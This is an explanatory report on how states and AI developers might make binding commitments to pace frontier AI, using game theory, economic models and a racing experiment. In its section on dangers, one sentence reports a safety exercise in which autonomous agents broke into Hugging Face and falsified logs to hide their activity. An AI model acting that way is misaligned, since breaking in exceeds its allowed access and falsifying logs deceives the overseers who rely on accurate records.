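# Joint commitments among states and AI developers facing a shared risk

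## What joint commitments on AI are, and who could make them

In a joint commitment, two or more parties each promise to do something, or to refrain from it, because the others promise too. In arms control, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, each on condition that the other did so. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the parties would be states and frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. By the end of 2026, many of them had said publicly that they feared what such models could do, but they had made one another few promises that would have serious consequences if broken.

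Much of the argument is about speed. Racing means developing AI capability as fast as possible, regardless of the state of safety work. Pacing means limiting the speed of development to what safety research and institutions can keep up with. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The statement says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

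### Kinds of commitment

Lawyers usually call a promise binding when it has legal force. A drafter needs a wider definition, in which a commitment is binding to the degree that breaking it is difficult or damaging for the party that breaks it, whether because of law, reciprocity, penalties or physical limits. An informal understanding can therefore be more binding than a treaty that everyone ignores, if a violation by one side would lead the other to abandon it immediately.

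A *unilateral policy* is a rule that one actor sets for itself. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced two. It would delay the start of its next model's pre-training (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, and after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the waiting period as an initial measure, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Nobody promised Anthropic anything in return, so it can drop either rule, and the harm to it would be mainly to its reputation. Amodei thinks reputation matters a good deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded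 them, and says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He is an interested party and gives no count of cases, and he asks for legislation in the same essay.

A *conditional pledge* takes effect, or lapses, depending on what other parties do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such a scheme. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work when they hear of it. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. A conditional pledge lets a cautious firm avoid making concessions before its rivals do. It can also produce a deadlock, because if two firms each promise to pause once the other has paused, neither will pause.

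In a *voluntary joint pledge*, several parties make the same promise, but it is not legally binding. American developers made such a pledge in the accord they signed at the White House in September 2026. The first of the four versions in *Coordinated Pausing* is also a voluntary joint pledge and relies on public pressure to keep developers to the pause. Public pressure has not always been enough. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite leading companies that fell short of commitments to invest in safety.

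Heads of government make voluntary pledges too, sometimes without writing them down. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Its scope is also unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent speaks once of "any military decisions" and twice of "major" actions or operations. Most of what an army does would fall under the first wording but not the second, and no text settles which one the leaders meant. Reciprocity may still give the understanding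 some force, because if one side sees the other's forces abandon it, it has little reason to keep to it.

A *contract* is a promise that a court will enforce, by awarding damages or ordering a party to do what it promised. Developers can make contracts with each other, with outside evaluators or with chip suppliers. Contracts can be hard to enforce across borders. An American company, for example, would struggle to enforce a Californian court's judgment against a developer in Hangzhou.

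A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must keep their treaties in good faith, and a serious breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend or end the agreement. No international police force enforces treaties, so much of their binding force comes from reciprocity and from any sanctions that other states choose to add. Treaties bind states, not companies, so a government needs a domestic law to hold a developer to one.

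### The parties in late 2026

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed in September that development needs to slow. At the end of November, the appeals became more specific. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, collects them. Amodei proposed independent audits and giving government the power to block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was no way forward without regulation.

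David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, sees "regulatory capture" in Amodei's plan because audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large firm can absorb and a small one cannot. This is a serious objection to the particular rules, but weaker evidence that the developers' fear is insincere. Anthropic has delayed a model, and Business Standard reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, which OpenAI said hurt it competitively. These steps require a larger sacrifice than publishing an essay, though the companies themselves are the source for what they gave up.

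DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer, and its domestic rivals include Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford index that put the leading US model only 2.7 percent ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026, based on users' votes between competing answers. The article also gives prices per million output tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, of $3.96 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An American developer that slows down could therefore lose ground to Chinese developers as well as American ones.

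Governments can make promises to each other and can also compel the companies on their territory. At the Shenzhen talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two governments may be closer in practice than the speeches suggest. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Baker and colleagues (2025) report that China had already retreated from its own stricter safety proposals, and they attribute both governments' caution to fear of falling behind.

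Makers of advanced chips could join such commitments because training a frontier model takes thousands of their chips running for months. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The US government already uses this dependence by limiting which chips China can buy. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because the country was building its own supply.

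Other states have begun to organise, with different aims. In November the United States and nine partners (Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and disruption. Asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed and exclusive groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). A separate declaration, led by Finland, calls for AI to remain under human control. Britain had not signed it by late September (Wingate, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, 2026). Two months later Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The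 compact's intended elements include human control, openness about risks and checks by independent experts (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

### The dangers they name

*Loss of control* is the danger that AI systems will act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and that nobody will be able to stop or correct them. Worry about it has grown because developers now use models to help build the next ones. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, models do this work with little or no human involvement. Burnham told legislators that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, believes but is not certain that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Such uncertainty is typical of loss of control,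 which is a diffuse threat. The size, timing, trigger point or source of a diffuse threat is uncertain, so no single act clearly causes or prevents it.

Amodei's examples of *AI-enabled attacks* are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Burnham said that whoever had just crippled services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had used AI tools. An attack may also have no human attacker and result from a failure to control AI, as in an episode that VOA recounts from Reuters. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

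*Military escalation* could begin if commanders rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure, or if an AI accident in one country looks to the other like a deliberate strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, takes the first possibility seriously but told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could trigger or widen a war.

These lists have more in common than the fears behind them. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Bessent regards the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei wants frontier development to slow, but also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. All three men see a rival's lead as a danger in itself, so for them the benefits of a promise to hold back have to justify the risk of falling behind.

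### Two games

Baker and colleagues, drawing on the history of arms control, point out that extreme shared risks have led rivals to cooperate before. But a state that restrains itself alone may be at a strategic disadvantage. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two simple models of this problem. In both, parties A and B decide at the same time whether to hold back or race. The numbers are illustrative payoffs, not measurements, with A's listed first. They cover everything a party cares about, including its own safety.

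In the *prisoner's dilemma* the payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A gets one point more by racing in either case, so it does not need to guess what B will do, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A sincere promise from B to hold back does not help, because A would still get more by racing.

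A penalty for racing helps. If every party that races loses an amount *F*, its payoff from racing is 4 − *F* or 1 − *F*, and holding back is better in both cases when *F* is greater than 1.

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
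| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The lone racer now gets 3, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. A developer might see its situation this way if it believed a hastily built model could ruin its maker along with everyone else. If A is sure B will hold back, A holds back too. If A is sure B will race, A also races, because 2 is better than 0.

Usually A is unsure whether B will hold back. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will. Holding back gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A party that puts the probability at 60 percent expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it wants joint restraint most and thinks the other side will probably cooperate. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If joint restraint were worth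 6 instead of 4, a probability of 40 percent would be enough.

The right terms for an agreement depend on which game the parties are in. Parties in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties, because A gains from cheating even if it knows B is complying. Parties in a stag hunt need assurance, meaning good evidence that the others will keep their word, and may not need penalties. Some agreements need both, because a penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma a party that races alone faces a penalty of 2, but neither party is penalized if both race and the agreement collapses. The lone racer's payoff drops from 4 to 2, and A then holds back only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same.

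Public statements seldom show which game a party thinks it is in. The employees' remark about pressure not to be the only one slowing down fits both tables, since a party that holds back alone gets 0 in each. The tables differ in whether a party would still race if it were certain that the other would not.

### The order of the work

That question comes first for anyone drafting a joint commitment, and the rest of the work follows from the answer:

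1. Find out what keeps each party from restraint.
2. Turn the diffuse threat into something definite enough that parties will act on it.
3. Decide what to limit. One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.
4. Decide who has to join, and how much a hold-out, an actor that stays outside the agreement, could gain from the restraint of those inside.
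5. Write the terms, with any conditions, in a form that the law allows.
6. Arrange verification, the gathering of evidence by which one party checks whether another complies. The detection lag, the time between a violation and the moment the other parties learn of it, has to be short enough for them to respond.
7. Settle enforcement, which is whatever makes a violation cost more than it gains.
8. Agree on how to share information about dangers, for example through an incident channel, a line of contact for warnings about dangerous AI events such as the one that Washington and Beijing had agreed on but not yet put into operation by mid-November 2026.

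The order is not rigid. A drafter who finds no way to check a limit has to go back and choose a different one.

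## Finding out why parties who share a fear hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which rivals slow down together. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange and asks why firms that all want a pause cannot arrange one. Anyone drafting a joint commitment has to answer that question separately for each party, because a remedy for one obstacle may not work on another.

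### Four obstacles

Four questions help to find the obstacle in a given case.

1. Would the party rather see everyone hold back or everyone race? A party that prefers a general race perceives too little danger. Inspections and penalties will not win it over, since they protect a result it does not want.
2. How likely does it think the others are to hold back? A party that wants joint restraint but rates this chance as low is mistrustful, and needs better evidence of what the others will do.
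3. How much would it lose if it held back and the others raced? A large loss produces fear of falling behind, which can prevent restraint even where trust is fairly high. In the stag hunt, the two-thirds chance of cooperation that a party needed would fall to one-half if holding back alone paid 1 instead of 0.
4. How soon would it learn that another party had cheated, and how far ahead would the cheater be by then? If the news would come too late for a useful response, the obstacle is slow detection.

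Public answers to these questions are weak evidence. Hassabis lost nothing by saying he would pause under a condition that nobody was about to meet. A drafter can learn more from what a party gives up and what conditions it asks for. A demand for inspections suggests that the party mistrusts the others or worries that violations would be detected too slowly, while a demand that an absent rival join first suggests that it fears falling behind.

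A party can also rate the danger as very high and race anyway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. More warnings would do little to dissuade such officials, who have already accepted the danger.

For states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models some of these questions numerically. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A win by a state that paused carries no such risk, but pausing makes winning less likely. The main variable is how bad losing control would be relative to the value of winning safely.

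The formulas give two thresholds for a pair of equally capable states when the winner takes everything and the more capable state is fairly sure to win. If the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race (Preemption). Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects a race. This range (Trust) is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). If the loser keeps 30 percent of what the winner gets, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint is easier at any given level of danger when the loser has less to lose.

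The remaining case, Subversion, arises when one state has a large lead. A frontrunner that would win an even race 95 times in 100 is far enough ahead to pause alone. The laggard then sees a chance to win and races, unless the harm from losing control would be about 3.9 times the value of winning. Only the laggard stands in the way of a joint pause, so a drafter who spends months reassuring the frontrunner is addressing the wrong party.

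The preprint by Roussel and colleagues has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their categories are more useful than their thresholds, which change a good deal when the assumed 15 percent changes.

### A model of racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without a government making them.

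At every moment, each firm picks a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of disaster per unit of time. At a constant hazard rate of 0.7, for example, the firms have about a 50 percent chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold.

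A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise if they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate *r*. In the general model, the hazard may rise as the frontier moves further above the threshold, but the examples below use a constant hazard to simplify the arithmetic.

Suppose the firms start level with each other on the safety threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) and no disaster can occur, so each unit of current profit is worth

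1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate would. Each unit of current profit is then worth

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right-hand side, the model's lower cutoff, is the extra growth both firms would get by moving at speed 1 instead of *g*. When λ is below this cutoff, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing permanently, because either one can secure at least the payoff from racing together by racing, whatever its rival does.

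The upper cutoff comes from a firm that has a small lead and faces a rival that will always race. If the leader paces while the rival is still behind, the frontier stays on the threshold and the hazard is zero. The leader's profit grows at rate *g*α − β, because its rival is catching up at full speed. If this growth continued indefinitely, it would be worth 1 / (*r* − *g*α + β) for each unit of current profit. The rival will catch up, but pacing briefly is still worthwhile if racing is worth less than this amount, which is true when λ > (1 − *g*)α. The leader gives up only its own extra growth, since it cannot change its rival's speed.

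The argument holds only if one firm is ahead. A firm that is level or behind cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down, because a rival that is still racing would push the frontier above the threshold anyway.

With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, and joint racing is worth 1/(2 + λ). Pacing while a trailing rival races is worth 1/3.

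| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At a hazard rate of 0.3, both firms prefer a race that is certain to end in disaster eventually. The average wait is about 3.3 units of time, and at a discount rate of 3, a profit one unit away is worth only 5 percent of a profit today. "Too little perceived danger" can therefore describe even a firm that expects disaster but cares little about losses that far off, especially as these firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society.

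At a hazard of 0.7, both firms are 8 percent better off if both pace than if both race. Yet racing is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone, so both will race if each expects the other to. The obstacle to pacing is what the firms believe about each other, since their aims do not conflict.

At 1.2, a firm with a lead would rather pace for a while than race, even if its rival never slows. A firm whose strategy was to always race would therefore want to abandon it whenever it got ahead, which leaves pacing as the only equilibrium of the two strategies.

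### What fear of falling behind costs

Fudenberg and Koh use the same four values to work through a case with a leader. The hazard in their example rises with distance above the threshold, but racing yields the same payoff as it would at a constant hazard of 0.9, so both racing and pacing are possible. One firm stands on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and its rival is racing to catch up. If the leader paces until the rival draws level and the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. It gets 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

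If the rival instead starts pacing when it catches up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. So the leader should slow down if it gives its rival at least a 17 percent chance of reciprocating. The threshold is low only because the leader has little to lose. The calculation also treats the lead as a matter of money. A government that believes a rival's lead threatens its survival would demand a much higher chance.

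In this model, a stronger fear of falling behind widens the range of hazards in which an agreement would help. Suppose a rival's progress hurts a firm almost as much as the firm's own progress helps, with β at 1.9 instead of 1. The lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because the firms now gain hardly anything when both race. The upper cutoff does not contain β, so it stays at 1.0. For hazards between 0.05 and 1.0, both firms would then prefer to pace, but both may still race.

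Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and at a hazard of 0.3, where racing was the only equilibrium, pacing becomes one too. If a party holds back because it values the extra growth more than it fears the danger, funding safety research may therefore do more for an agreement than another round of talks. It will not remove mistrust, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards, even when safety advances almost as fast as development can go.

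Whether firms will pause also depends on when they start. If the frontier is already above the threshold, a pause leaves them exposed until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms will wait only if catching up takes less than about 0.07 units of time. If it takes longer, they race, even though both would have paced had they started at the threshold. An agreement that was in both parties' interest can therefore stop being so while they negotiate.

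### How slow detection undermines pacing

So far each firm has seen immediately what the other is doing. In reality, a developer can train and use a model internally long before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag, *L*. A firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only *L* units of time after the firm develops it. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then races.

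A cheater that starts to race therefore has *L* units of time before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which it keeps, because both firms now race at the same speed. The payoff from cheating, *B*(*L*), adds the profits made while the rival is still pacing to those made once both are racing. With the values above and a constant hazard, Proposition 4 of the paper becomes

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*)) / (1.5 + λ) + *e*^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) / (2 + λ).

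With no lag, the first term vanishes and cheating pays 1/(2 + λ), the same as joint racing. Pacing pays 0.4 in every case, so the longest lag at which it survives, *L*\*, is the one that makes *B*(*L*) equal to 0.4. Rearranging gives

*e*^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*\*) = 0.8(2 + λ)(1 − λ).

At a hazard of 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 2.7 × 0.3 = 0.648. Its natural logarithm is −0.434, and dividing by −2.2 gives a longest lag of about 0.20. At a hazard of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 2.9 × 0.1 = 0.232. Its natural logarithm is −1.461, and dividing by −2.4 gives a longest lag of about 0.61.

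| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

If the hazard is 0.7 and the lag 0.5, for example, cheating yields 0.427, and two firms that would have kept their word under prompt detection now cheat. The same lag would be harmless at a hazard of 0.9. Parties therefore need faster detection when they think the technology is less dangerous.

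A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. If two firms start level and each expects the other to race, both will race whatever the lag.

The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers a harsher case, where a firm that stops cannot start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and the rival keeps raising the risk for both. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from going on.

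Fudenberg and Koh then add mistrust, so that each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. They analyse a setting in which each firm would prefer to stop at once if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, firms may either stop immediately or race for ever. When trust is high, an endless race between two rational firms is very unlikely.

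A modest improvement in monitoring can do harm. When firms learn of each other's decisions somewhat faster, each has a reason to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If both wait, the equilibrium in which they both stop immediately no longer exists. It returns when detection becomes fast enough. If an agreement only modestly improves monitoring between two parties who partly trust each other, it may therefore need to specify that they stop on the same day, so that neither can wait for the other.

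### What the model leaves out

The model has only two firms. If a third stayed outside the agreement, the frontier could keep rising whatever the other two did. Both firms also know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold exactly, whereas real parties disagree about both. Nobody in the model controls *g*, but a real developer that slowed down could move staff and computing power to safety research, which would make pacing more attractive than it is in the model. Pacing would be less attractive if the slowdown cut the revenue that pays for this research.

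Fudenberg and Koh do not calibrate the model, so the lags in the table are not in months or years. If firms discount profits at 30 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 implies that one unit of time is ten years. A hazard of 0.7 then means about 7 percent a year, and the tolerable lag of 0.20 is two years. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the same lag is four years. Neither figure should go into an agreement, but a drafter can use the directional findings that a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain and that a higher hazard makes a longer lag tolerable.

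Firms in the model also calculate perfectly. Whether people under competitive pressure behave in a similar way is a question for experiments.

### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

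In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose unsafe development, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

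Players who chose unsafe development risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race, though only a winner or a player who tied could suffer one. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so unsafe play went undetected for only one round.

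Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict unsafe play. Both predictions failed. Unsafe choices made up 55.8 percent of choices in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group, and the choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

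The researchers added the 10 percent group only after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Its members played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. That difference is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it disappears in the regressions, which control for nationality and other characteristics. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

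The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The prize went to whoever was ahead by any margin, so a slight lead was worth a great deal at every level of risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, playing safe throughout earns 9 points from the rounds and half of the prize, 59 in all. A single unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so expected earnings are about 99.

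With their predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. The effect appears in all the main regressions that include the rival's last move, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance (*p* = 0.057).

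The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, players who were further ahead played unsafe less often when both players had just played safe (*p* = 0.048). This result is not significant if the regression leaves out a player's first-round choice (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. These patterns came from a search after the main predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them.

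The setback also fell on only one player, so the study did not test how people treat a shared disaster. It does offer some support for the idea that parties act unsafely in reaction to each other's unsafe conduct, and that raising the stakes for each party separately may change little. A drafter who finds a developer cutting corners on safety should check what its rivals have recently done before concluding that it doesn't care about the danger.

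### The case against restraint

Some critics welcome the obstacles to restraint. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. David Sacks's complaint about the fixed cost of audits is a version of this warning. A joint slowdown also resembles a cartel, which is one reason competition law may hinder it.

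The model partly addresses this concern. Its pacing strategy slows only the leader, while a firm that is behind continues at full speed until it catches up, so a commitment written that way would reduce the incumbent's lead. The two firms also would not slow down just to make money. With no hazard, racing together would be worth 0.5 and pacing together only 0.4, so they agree to pace only when the danger is great enough to outweigh the lost growth.

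This second point assumes that development costs nothing, which critics could fairly reject. If each new AI system costs its maker billions of dollars, two leading firms might welcome an excuse to stop spending, whatever the danger. The model also includes no newcomers for the incumbents to keep out. So the incumbency objection remains a good reason to inspect the terms of a commitment, especially whether its limits apply only at the frontier and whether smaller firms would bear the same fixed costs.

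Other critics object that restraint hands the lead to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh trace versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued in October 2025 that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It gave the example of Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic, treating racing as the better choice for each developer whatever the others do.

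The critics are right that holding back alone is a mistake in a wide range of cases. At a hazard of 0.7, a leading firm that paces while its rival races does worse than if it had raced too. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of two equally matched states is justified in pausing alone only if losing control would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. But a conditional pledge need not require anyone to hold back alone, and at the same hazard of 0.7 both firms do better if they pace together.

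The best reply is that when the danger is above the upper cutoff, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more than the ground it loses. Expecting the rival to race is then no longer a sufficient reason to race. This applies only to a party that is ahead, and only while it stays ahead. That party must also believe the danger is above the cutoff, and the critics who most want to keep the lead tend to be the least convinced of this.

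## Turning a diffuse threat into one that parties will act on

Unlike the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real developers and governments do not know where the safety threshold is. They may be far from causing anything irreversible, or they may already have gone too far. They can all regard such a threat as grave and still do nothing, because none can see that its own restraint would make the difference.

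The most useful evidence on this problem comes from experiments about climate change, another shared danger with an uncertain tipping point. Researchers distinguish between uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be and uncertainty about what would trigger it. Uncertainty about the trigger damages cooperation much more.

### An example with ten parties

Suppose ten parties can each give up to 20 units of restraint, where a unit might stand for a few weeks of delay. A party's first 10 units cost it 0.1 each, and the other 10 cost 1 each. Each unit benefits every party by 0.05, no matter who gives it. If the total falls short of a threshold, a disaster costs each party 15. These numbers come from an experiment in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), where players were paid in euros.

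If everyone knows that the threshold is 150, the parties can reach it by giving 15 units each. A party that withheld its last five units would save 5, but the group would miss the threshold, and the party would lose 0.25 in ordinary benefits and 15 from the disaster. It therefore gives them. If it expected the others to give very little, it would withhold them, because it could not bring the total to 150 on its own. The parties are therefore in a stag hunt, and each needs assurance that the others will contribute.

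Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. The average is still 150 and the disaster is as bad as before. But each extra unit above 100 now lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to each party. With the ordinary benefit of 0.05, the giver gets back 0.20 from a unit that costs it 1. No party therefore gives any of its expensive units, and giving stops at 100, where the disaster is still certain. The next unit would bring the ten parties a total of 2, twice what it costs, but nine-tenths of that would go to parties other than the giver.

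Strictly, a party can gain by withholding even its cheap units. If the total is 100 and a party withdraws its ten cheap units, it saves 1 and loses only 0.5, because disaster is no more likely at 90 than at 100. If every party reasons this way, nobody gives anything and each loses 15. If each had given 20 units, each would have lost only 1.

The uncertainty the parties can tolerate depends on the width *W* of the range in which the threshold lies. An expensive unit returns 0.05 + 15/*W* to the party that gives it, which covers its cost of 1 only if *W* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The parties are in a stag hunt if the range is narrower than this and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

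A larger disaster raises the dividing line. If each party stood to lose 95 instead of 15, the line would be at a width of 100, and the parties could sustain full restraint even in the uncertain case above. A government that thinks advanced AI could kill most of its citizens may therefore need to know the trigger point much less precisely than one that expects an expensive accident.

### The threshold experiments

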